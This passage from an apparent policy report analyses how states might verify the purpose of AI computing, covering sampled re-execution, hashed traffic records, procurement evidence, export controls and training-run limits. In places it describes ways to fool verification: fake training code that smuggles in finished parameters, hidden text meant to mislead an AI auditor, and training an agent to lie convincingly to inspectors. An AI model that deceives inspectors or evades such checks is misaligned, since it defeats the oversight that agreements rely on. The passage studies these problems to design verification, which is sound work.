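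General research is different because it has no stable routine. In the earlier example, States A, B and C each spend 40 percent of their chip time, or 86 million chip-hours, on small experiments. If an average experiment used eight chips for ten hours, each state would run about 12,000 experiments a day. Twenty-five inspectors working eight-hour days could check every log entry at one minute each, so the number of jobs is manageable. But the inspectors would also need to know what to look for, which is hard when a research program is supposed to try new things. They would not have a stable record like the years of weather forecasting that Christidis could compare each job with.

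The list of users would also be less helpful. Research agents might submit most of the jobs, under project accounts rather than personal ones. On a shared cluster, one team might work for a software company and an intelligence agency in the same week. A guard can refuse a visitor from a missile laboratory, but has less basis for a decision if the visitor's employer serves both kinds of customer.

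Access control has a deeper weakness for AI research. The Indian missile engineers needed the Cray itself, because monsoon forecasts were no use to them. An intelligence agency that wants a powerful AI model doesn't need access to the cluster, because it can ask the researchers for a copy of the model once they have finished it.

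## What access to code, data and prompts would add

The inspector of China's weather computer could see the names of programs and how long they ran. Inspectors of an AI research program could ask for far more, including its code, its models' training data and its agents' prompts. With these, they could answer questions about purpose that they couldn't answer by counting chip-hours. But this access would also show a rival some of a state's most valuable secrets.

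### Repeating a sample of the work

An operator could write code and prompts only to show to inspectors, so the inspectors would first have to confirm that the chips ran them. Baker and colleagues propose checking this by repeating some of the work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Inspectors would pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, train the first of each pair with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the second. For inference, they would pick prompts at random and check whether the declared model gives the declared answers.

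Inspectors need less compute if they repeat only a sample of a training run. Suppose State A declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, with checkpoints that divide it into 1,000 equal stretches, and the inspectors repeat 20 of them. That takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about six days on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. If a tenth of the stretches were false, the inspectors would have an 88 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

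A dishonest operator might still pass. Baker and colleagues describe fake training code that copies finished parameters hidden in the data, so rerunning it would produce a perfect match. One defense is to require that the training data be in random order, which defeats any trick that depends on a particular order. Another is to check that each checkpoint has memorized the most recent training examples. But nobody can shuffle the data in advance if the model generates it during training, as an agent does when it learns by trial and error. An agent that breaks into networks might well learn this way, so verification could be weakest for State C's most revealing work. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may be able to compensate by examining how the model generated its data.

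The two states also need somewhere to repeat the computations. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting state supplies and runs a small cluster, so it can trust the results. The inspected state controls the space around the cluster, so it can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit the information that leaves to a single word such as "pass".

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rivals could ever agree to trust the same chip. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes a system that doesn't require them to:

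1. A device on the network cable reads the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips. It turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the data.
2. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching traffic into a sealed-off computing area inside its own data center.
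4. Three small clusters in that area repeat the work and check it against the rules. Each state trusts one of them, and a third party trusts the other.
5. A result leaves the area only if all three clusters agree.

The design is still a draft, and engineers have yet to build the whole system and try to break it. One advantage is that if someone invents a better way to detect forbidden work next year, inspectors can apply it to this year's recorded traffic. The operator also can't rewrite a prompt after its hash has been sent off-site.

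The number of checks inspectors need depends on how rare the problem is, and hardly at all on the size of the program. Cankaya calculates that 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a problem that affects 1 percent of the records, and that a problem affecting 0.1 percent requires 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Rarer problems are much easier to miss. In the earlier example, each of the three states runs about 12,000 experiments a day, or nearly 1.1 million in 90 days. If 100 of State C's experiments concerned a planned break-in, 3,000 checks would have only a 24 percent chance of including one. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every problem they come across. They would recognize a false record because the results don't match, but an offensive experiment might look ordinary.

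### What a match proves

A match shows that the declared computation took place. Baker and colleagues separate this from the question of whether the work followed the rules, such as a requirement that training data contain no weapons designs. To answer that question, someone has to examine the data, code or model as well as repeat the computation.

Neither answer explains why anyone wanted the work done. If States B and C both declared that they had trained an agent to find flaws in power-station software, fully confirming both declarations wouldn't show which state planned to repair the flaws.

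Cankaya's system would record enough to check workloads against many different rules, but the paper warns that a workload's intended purpose "can be hard to define programmatically". Software can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether the model's answers are evidence of a forbidden use takes judgment.

### What each kind of content could show

Some kinds of content that inspectors could read are much more revealing than others. The table gives rough estimates for the three-state example, assuming the content is genuine.

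| Content | Telling A from B and C | Telling B from C |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Often possible, for example if A's data comes from shoppers | Possible if C's data comes from a foreign network |
| Reward functions | Often possible | Weak evidence, since both reward finding flaws |
| Test suites | Often possible | Strong evidence if the tests copy a particular foreign network |
| Agents' instructions | Usually possible once the work is specialized | Strong evidence if they name a target or a customer |
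| Prompts and outputs | Usually possible once the work is specialized | Strong evidence if they include repairs or a plan of attack |

Training data shows what a model could have learned. A large collection of customer complaints would suggest a commercial product, while examples of malicious software would fit both B and C. Developers can also disguise data. Baker and colleagues mention biological sequences altered to hide what a model is learning. Inspectors could look for odd statistical patterns or trace a sample of the data back to its source, but the source may be compromised.

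A reward function is more specific, because it shows what behavior the developers want more of. State B might give its agent points for repairs that work, and State C might give points for staying hidden after a break-in. But defenders also need agents that hide well, to test whether their security teams would notice an intruder. And State C could reward repairs in some training runs, because it has its own networks to protect.

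Test suites, the tasks developers use to decide whether a new model is better than the last, may be more revealing. Suppose inspectors find that a program tests its agents on a detailed copy of one foreign electricity company's network. They might expect to find this in 30 percent of offensive programs and 2 percent of defensive ones. A defensive program might run such tests to study equipment that is also used at home. The likelihood ratio would be 15, so an inspector who began with even odds would be 94 percent sure that the program was offensive.

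Finding no such copy would be much less informative. It would lower the probability of an offensive purpose only from 50 to 42 percent, because most offensive programs in this example don't have one either. Inspecting content can therefore be much better for exposing State C than for clearing State B, which would make it less useful in an agreement whose members mostly want to reassure each other.

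Instructions, prompts and outputs come closest to showing how a model is used. An instruction might name the agency that wants the work, and an output might be a fix ready to send to a software maker. But Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every running copy. They suggest security strict enough to keep the model from leaving a particular data center. Otherwise, inspectors could read every prompt at one site while an intelligence agency used another copy elsewhere.

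### "Improve the next model"

Much of an automated research program would contain nothing as revealing as a foreign network. Suppose an agent in each of the three states receives the instruction "improve the next model". It looks for a way to train with less compute, tries 200 small changes, and keeps those that raise the score on a set of programming problems. The code, data, reward, tests and agent's report could all be the same in the three states.

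An inspector who read all the code, data and prompts would learn what each agent was trying to achieve. But all three objectives are the same, and the states differ only in what they plan to do with the better model. The inspector would still have to guess which records belonged to which state, with a one-in-six chance of matching them all correctly. Unlike the failure of chip counts, this one doesn't depend on how much the inspector can see, because the program doesn't yet contain information about how each state will use the model.

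The specialized work comes later and may be a tiny part of the program. If one job in 1,000 is specialized, a random sample of 300 jobs has a 26 percent chance of including one. Inspectors could improve their odds by concentrating on the last few weeks, or on jobs that use unfamiliar data. But they would then rely on the operator's descriptions to choose what to check, unless software inside the sealed area scanned all the jobs first.

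### The work that stays closed

A state might accept this kind of reading for its commercial models but refuse it for anything related to national security. Inspectors could then read what shoppers ask an assistant, for example, but not what intelligence officers ask the same model, even though the officers' prompts would worry a rival most.

Suppose an agreement lets each state keep 10 percent of its chip time closed to inspectors. In the three-state example, that is 21.6 million chip-hours, twice what the inspectors earlier left unverified. Inspectors could confirm that the closed work stayed within 10 percent, but State C could fit its whole search for a way into foreign networks within that limit.

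The size of the exemption could be a clue if each state chose its own. State A might ask to close 2 percent of its work while B and C each asked for 40. This would help inspectors identify A but not tell B from C, since both have security work to hide. If every state received the same 10 percent, all three would probably use it, and the inspectors would learn nothing from its use.

Negotiators could instead decide access site by site. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military installations, so that monitoring them exposes less. A state could then open its commercial sites more easily. But it would still run its military models at closed sites, and it could move a model there from an open one.

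Nuclear negotiators accepted a similar gap in 1963. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on all nuclear tests would sometimes have required on-site inspections. Early that year, as Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such intrusive checks. An AI agreement could similarly cover only the work that states are willing to show, and so leave out the work that made them want an agreement.

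### Why a peaceful state might refuse

A refusal to open the code would be weak evidence of bad intentions. Daley draws on an argument by Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe about why arms control is so rare. Each state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst in facilities that do both permitted and forbidden work.

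This trade-off is hardest to manage in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", one of four combinations of distinguishability and integration. Integration is their term for how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: states can choose among several ways to verify a limit | Warships and aircraft: limited access can be enough |
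| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Drones and cyber weapons: states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them |

Reading code and prompts can make it easier to tell two AI programs apart, but AI would still be just as widely used. Scher and Thiergart expect that if governments ever need this kind of verification, a model's code and parameters could be among their most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons.

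State B's best evidence that its program is defensive would be a list of flaws in its own power stations, with a plan to repair each one. Until the repairs are finished, a rival could use that list to attack State B, so its leaders would have good reason to withhold it even if they were honest about the program's purpose.

Daley would require "filterability", which means that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. For a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors might only need to report whether the state complied. Filtering evidence of a program's purpose is harder, because the same list of flaws may be both the evidence and the secret.

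A machine could read the list without showing it to anyone. In Cankaya's Agentic Witnessing method, an AI auditor examines private files and replies only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Two states could install such an auditor in the sealed area and ask it whether any instruction names a network on the other's territory. The answer to this narrow question would be useful and would not reveal State B's flaws. But State C could call its target "site 14" and keep the record of what that name means in another building. It might also hide text in the files that tricks the auditor into giving the wrong answer.

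Inspectors could also learn secrets from many short replies. A reply chosen from four options can carry two bits, so 1,000 questions could extract up to 2,000 bits, or 250 characters of ordinary computer text. That is too little to steal a model but enough to reveal a password or describe one unrepaired flaw. Daley therefore wants tests of how much such systems leak when inspectors ask repeatedly and combine the answers with other intelligence. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley cautions that these results don't show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

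Better analysis may even make agreement harder. If a rival's AI can infer more from every reply, the inspected state has reason to release less. The inspecting state is then less certain and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state worry more about spying. Daley thinks careful testing could slow this cycle but not end it.

### When the instructions are a cover story

A state could disclose all its code, data and prompts and still mislead the people reading them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. The operators presented their work as defensive testing for a security company and split it into small tasks that looked harmless individually.

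An inspector who repeated that work would have found that the model had received those prompts and given those answers. The story in the prompts was false, but it was plausible because real defenders give such instructions too. Lohn's list of services that governments provide to help others defend themselves includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a network to find its weak points.

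Anthropic uncovered the campaign, so access to content was useful. But Anthropic was examining activity on its own service and did not have to protect the operators' secrets. Inspectors in State C would see a small sample, perhaps only through an auditor who could give one of four answers. If the tasks were spread over many agents, a random sample might include one agent that checked a password and another that summarized a manual, with nothing to connect the two.

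### Questioning the agents

Inspectors might learn more by asking the AI agents what they were doing. As AI takes over research, there will be fewer people to interview. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, its main model of 2023, and a highly automated program might need far fewer. Inspectors could put the same question to 1,000 copies of an agent, compare the answers with its logs, and then erase the copies so that none could leak secrets.

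Inspectors would first have to establish that they were interviewing the right model. They could check by having it repeat some of its earlier work, because a different model would be unlikely to reproduce the same answers. Many agents start each task with only the instructions and files they receive, so the inspectors would also have to restore the ones used in the earlier work. If they already had the complete files, the interview might add little to reading them.

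Even an honest agent can't reveal a purpose that nobody has told it. An agent instructed to "improve the next model" has no more information about a future cyberattack than most workers at Oak Ridge had about the atomic bomb. If inspectors asked why its owner wanted a better model, it could only guess, and they might mistake a fluent guess for evidence. The agents in the 2025 campaign could have sincerely told an inspector that they were testing a client's defenses.

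The owner could also train an agent to lie by rewarding it whenever a mock inspector believes its cover story. The agent can practice the story millions of times, while a human researcher who has to repeat one may get nervous, contradict a colleague or decide to tell the truth. Inspectors could look for records of that training if the owner ran it on a cluster they could inspect.

Governments could instead agree on how the agents must behave. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time with a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of "AI whistleblowers", which would try to report violations as well as refuse to take part. Such an agent would need a rule it could apply to what it sees.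 It could report an order to attack a particular network, but would have nothing to report if it were told to train a better model. A state could also remove the behavior or never install it, though Baker and colleagues point out that the people involved could report this themselves.

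## Evidence outside the data center and rules that ignore purpose

An AI agent may not know its owner's plans, but the people who run a research program still sign contracts, hire staff and give the results to someone. A rival can look for traces of these steps without entering the data center. It can instead negotiate rules that apply to computing regardless of its purpose.

### What outside evidence can separate

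| Evidence | Ends it can separate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Military procurement records | Economic from the other two; defensive from offensive if they name a task or target | They show what a buyer wanted, and armies keep their most sensitive requests secret |
| Contracts with AI companies | Economic from the other two | The company may have many civilian customers, and free models need no contract |
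| Staff with security clearances | Economic from the other two | People who protect networks need clearances too |
| Classified or isolated sites | Economic from the other two | Hospitals and drug companies also isolate their networks |
| Integration with weapons | Economic from the other two, and occasionally defensive from offensive | It happens late, and most weapons can serve both ends |
| Deployment | All three | It happens last, and the owner can add a secret use |

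Most of this evidence, like the move to a classified site in the earlier calculation, would help an inspector pick out State A but not tell State B from State C. For example, if a research program suddenly advertises for engineers with security clearances, it probably has a government customer. But an engineer who protects power stations may also need a clearance, to read secret warnings about attackers, so the advertisement doesn't show whether the engineer will work on attack or defense.

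### What the Chinese army asked for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines a collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some are plainly military, such as a request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Others, such as requests for better forecasts of waves and fog, could have come from a shipping company. An observer knows that these forecasts have a military customer only because the PLA published the requests.

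The requests are less helpful for telling defense from attack. One sought software to test the strength of various encryption methods, which could help China protect its own networks or read other people's messages. The methods probably included MISTY1, a standard that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want to read old messages as well as current ones. MISTY1's likely inclusion is a much better clue to purpose than a power reading, because China has little need to protect its networks with a retired Japanese cipher. But it isn't conclusive, because engineers based KASUMI, a cipher for mobile phone networks, on MISTY1, so a defender might also have reason to study MISTY1.

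In other cases, the researchers could not tell whom the PLA wanted to watch. Several requests described tools for searching phones and social media accounts, and the targets could have been soldiers, Chinese civilians or anyone else.

The collection also lacks classified documents and requests for major weapons systems, and many of the projects were small experiments with deadlines of three to six months. The originals are no longer online, which makes the findings harder for others to check. A government that learns its rivals read its requests can stop publishing them, so this kind of evidence may get worse as more people use it.

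Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which the PLA sought tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download. The PLA's procurement website posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred notices about DeepSeek would be one in 45,000. The documents are good evidence that parts of the PLA want to use DeepSeek's models, but not of how much the PLA uses them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters had been unable to verify all of these documents.

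A request is also only the first step in procurement. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analyzed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded to 1,560 organizations. An award shows that a supplier agreed to provide something, but not that it worked. Reuters also reviewed patents and research papers but, according to The Jerusalem Post, could not establish whether all the products in them existed.

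Finished equipment is better evidence of purpose. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* describes the P60, a military vehicle from the state-owned arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek. That copy of the model clearly has a military use, but an army needs vehicles for both defense and invasion.

### One model with many customers

In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI models. The examples in this table come from two IANS articles about that report, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) and *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and from Cheung and Lau. Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

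| User or buyer | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Qwen | Answering guests and hosts, about 80,000 exchanges a day |
| PLA, medical request | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting medical records and assisting doctors |
| PLA, command system request | DeepSeek and Qwen | Development work on the system |
| PLA, cyber training request | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |
| Fighter jet designers in Shenyang | DeepSeek | Aeronautical research |
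| Chinese police | DeepSeek | Drafting documents |

Even if inspectors had accounted for every chip-hour used to train these models, the table would be the same, because the developers made general models and other people decided what to do with them. The PLA's medical request also shows how an isolated computer can mislead an observer. The PLA wanted the model to run locally, a sensible precaution for a hospital with private records as well as for a hacking unit.

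The model in the request for attack training was meant for a cyber range. Defenders such as the AI Security Institute also use cyber ranges, so the request does not establish an offensive purpose, even though it looks like the best evidence of one. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Contracts and payments reveal little about who uses such models. Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, although DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families. A military unit could also download a model without a contract or payment. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which helped to lead the investigation, warned that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. According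 to War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), Chinese models grew from 1 percent of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later, which leaves a great many copies to trace.

A company's product can help the army of a rival state. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A perfect record of how the American companies used their chips would have shown only some extra inference for customers.

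### American defense contracts

In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced that it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four were already selling general models to the public. The contracts showed that the companies had a military customer, but did not make their research military.

The amounts were too small to stand out in a compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2025. If the company had received the full $200 million that year and spent all of it on chips, the military work would have been about 3 percent of the total, which an inspector could easily mistake for an ordinary rise in demand.

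Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* also lists partnerships between arms manufacturers and AI companies: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. These partnerships are useful evidence because they connect a general model with a company whose main business is defense. But Anduril, for example, makes both attack drones and systems that shoot drones down.

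The terms of a contract can reveal more than the fact that it exists. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department argued publicly about whether the company could forbid the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder reported that researchers at Georgetown University counted such conflicts among the weaknesses of the American position. Foreign governments learned which uses the department was unwilling to rule out, but not whether it planned any of them. They learned this only because the dispute became public, and most customers and suppliers settle their terms in private.

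A rival may also see military ties where there are none. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, by repeatedly treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The absence of a defense contract would do little to reassure a government that thinks this way.

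### Making restraint credible

If outsiders cannot find out a program's purpose, its government could try to prove that its intentions are peaceful. Patell and Guest consider a demanding case, in which the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten other states' survival. Those states might attack first to prevent this. Patell and Guest define "restraint" as a credible commitment not to use such power against another country's existence.

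A promise alone is not enough, because an aggressive government would make it too. If such a government values domination at 100 points and would lose 20 points of reputation by breaking its word, it would still gain 80. The promise becomes believable only if the government would lose at least 100 points by breaking it, and the gain from advanced AI may be far larger than any ordinary loss of reputation.

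Spending money in advance works even less well. If the government spends 20 points on a gesture of peace, those points are gone whatever it does later, so domination is still worth 100. It also has a strong reason to make the gesture, because doing so keeps rivals from attacking until the government is ready. Patell and Guest add that leaders change, and the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

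Their proposals vary in how much a rival could check:

| Proposal | What a rival could check now | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | The words | Whether leaders will keep them |
| Laws giving Congress more control over first strikes | The laws | Whether a president will obey them or act covertly |
| Leaders with a record of caution | Their careers | Their successors, or how power will change them |
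| Respect for other states' sovereignty in the rules for AI behavior | The published rules | Whether every model follows them |
| AI chips held abroad as a deposit | The number of chips | Whether losing them would matter enough |
| AI systems that cannot or will not help to conquer | Very little | The abilities of known systems, and whether secret ones exist |
| Weapons that work only in response to an attack | Very little | Whether the limit is real, and whether other weapons lack it |
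| Automatic loss of important assets after a first strike | Very little | Whether the trigger works and nobody can fool it |

The last three would be the most reassuring, but they depend on verification that does not yet exist. To trust a guarantee about AI systems, a rival would have to confirm that every known system lacked the dangerous ability or would refuse to use it, and that there were no unknown systems. Compute accounting could help rule out unknown systems by making it harder to hide a large data center, but it would not help check the known ones. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's parameters can train the refusals away with little compute. The guarantee would also have to cover any more powerful system that the AI helped to build.

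A deposit of chips is easier to check because inspectors can count them. The United States could keep part of its AI hardware in a country it does not control and use the chips remotely for ordinary work. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is one of the few proposals in which a count of chips provides evidence about future behavior, since the owner risks losing them. But an aggressive state might decide that an attack was worth the loss, or take the chips back by force.

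Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are uncertain, as most would be. For example, a rival might see a 50 percent chance that such powerful AI is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it for conquest. Multiplying these gives a risk of 12.5 percent. If several modest measures halved the chance that the United States would use the AI for conquest, the risk would fall to about 6 percent. A rival that would go to war only if the risk reached 10 percent would then not do so, even though nobody had proved anything about American intentions.

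### The chip rules of October 2022

A government that doubts a rival's promises can try to limit the rival's capabilities. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, commit human rights abuses, and produce modern weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. Earlier controls had relied more on the buyer's identity and intended use. Such controls are weak safeguards in China, where the government encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, a policy known as military-civil fusion.

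The new rule for chips was mostly arithmetic. Officials multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a license if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with others. For the H100, the first figure is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A Chinese children's hospital therefore faced the same restriction on H100s as a Chinese missile laboratory. The rule depended on the buyer's country regardless of purpose, so American hospitals and missile laboratories could buy H100s without limit.

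Supporters can point to later evidence that civilian chips help the Chinese military. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests for commercial language models, many of them trained on American-designed chips. A license condition forbidding military use would probably not have prevented this, because the developers could have complied during training and released the models afterwards.

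Critics reply that the rule stops a lot of harmless work and is still easy to get around. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with about the same AI calculation speed as the H100 but slower links to other chips, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for link speed. CSET describes large-scale smuggling that undermines the controls, and TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* points out that training on another model's answers can get around them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia loses sales because of the rule, but his argument has some support from Cheung and Lau, who found that one of the largest suppliers of DeepSeek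 tools to the PLA bases its machines mainly on Huawei's chips.

These objections show that the controls can be evaded, but the controls still have an effect. A smuggled chip costs more than a legal one, and a company that has to hide its purchases will find it harder to assemble 100,000 chips in one place. The fair comparison is with a rule based on end use, which a military could evade through any civilian company that also had it as a customer.

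The United States brought end use back into its export rules in January 2026. The Commerce Department began to consider sales of some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case, on the condition that buyers not use them for military purposes. Chinese companies could then buy better hardware for harmless work, but American officials had to rely on a promise about use, as they did with supercomputers in the 1990s. That promise is hard to check because so many of the organizations in CSET's award notices are not traditional arms suppliers. These organizations won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

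### Monitoring only military computing

One way to spare harmless work would be to monitor only the computing that armed forces do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which has experience in nuclear monitoring, suggest this in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that limits on all general AI might harm innovation, privacy and competition, so states could start with tamper-resistant monitoring of military systems. They also suspect that more compute increases risk more predictably in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this.

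Inspectors would first have to decide which computing is military. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI systems as those that military institutions develop, operate or use. Under this definition, Qwen becomes a military AI system once a PLA hospital uses it to draft records, and the models of the four American companies with defense contracts also qualify. Monitoring would then extend to the data centers of most leading AI companies, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

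A narrower definition would cover only systems that armed forces develop themselves. It would protect Airbnb's chatbot from inspection, but an army could escape monitoring by buying from a company. In the three-state example, State C could move its whole program to a software company, keep the same chips and researchers, and no longer count as military under the definition. State B might be monitored more closely than State C if State B's army ran its network defenses.

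Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that military and civilian AI are technically difficult to tell apart. They compare the problem with biological weapons, where negotiators have failed for decades to agree on inspections. They also describe the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked very similar. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons because their warhead arrangements differed. There is no such difference between an army's copy of a language model and a hotel's.

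The proposal could still be useful for systems that everyone agrees are military, such as software that steers a missile. A state might accept monitoring of these systems first and argue about general models later. But many such systems are small, so a limit on their compute may not restrain them much.

### Limits on all large training runs

A limit on the size of training runs applies whether or not a run is military. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would apply the same test to States A, B and C without having to tell them apart. The unverified 5 percent of each state's work would also be too small to hide a run above the limit.

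*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a strong case for this approach. It accepts that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail because AI's uses are hard to distinguish and it is widely used, the two conditions that define Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". But a project to develop superintelligence would need the largest data centers, which other states can see. Hospitals and banks also cannot depend on a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so inspecting such a project should expose fewer unrelated secrets. States could help by keeping the chips for large training runs separate from those that run military models.

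Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections would not have to be perfect. They assume that racing to superintelligence could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democratic government even in the winning state. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p should do the same if:

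10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Even weak inspections could provide that much confidence.

The result depends heavily on how bad it would be to win the race alone. If the lone racer got 9.5 points instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 67 percent confident that the other wouldn't race. If it got 12, each would do better by racing whatever the other did, and no amount of inspection would change that. Governments that expect to control their AI and use it wisely may well believe the figure is 12. Inspectors can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on the consequences of the technology.

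Superintelligence projects can also be hard to distinguish from commercial ones. Several American companies openly say that they want to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and they develop it in the same data centers that serve their customers. A very large training run may therefore produce a commercial product and also be a step toward superintelligence. Inspectors can see that the run is large but cannot separate the two aims, and the limit works only because it covers both.

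The rule would also block large runs that have a harmless purpose. If State A's developer needed 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that would help chemists find new medicines, the rule would stop it just as it would stop State C. Negotiators might want to exempt medical research, but inspectors would then have to judge purpose again. A general model trained under the exemption could also be fine-tuned for network attacks in minutes. To avoid this, states could run exempt projects jointly or let inspectors control what happens to the finished model, but either option would require them to reveal much more than a chip count does.

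The limit would not affect smaller projects, including most medical research and consumer products, and a state could keep using the models it already had. State C's agents could therefore keep using an existing model to look for ways into foreign networks. Katzke and Futerman suggest separate agreements for narrower dangers such as automated cyberwarfare, military drones and biological weapons. Those agreements would have to distinguish an attack from a security test, or a weapon from a vaccine, while a limit on large training runs would not. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that scattered or more efficient training would make even the limit on large runs harder to enforce.
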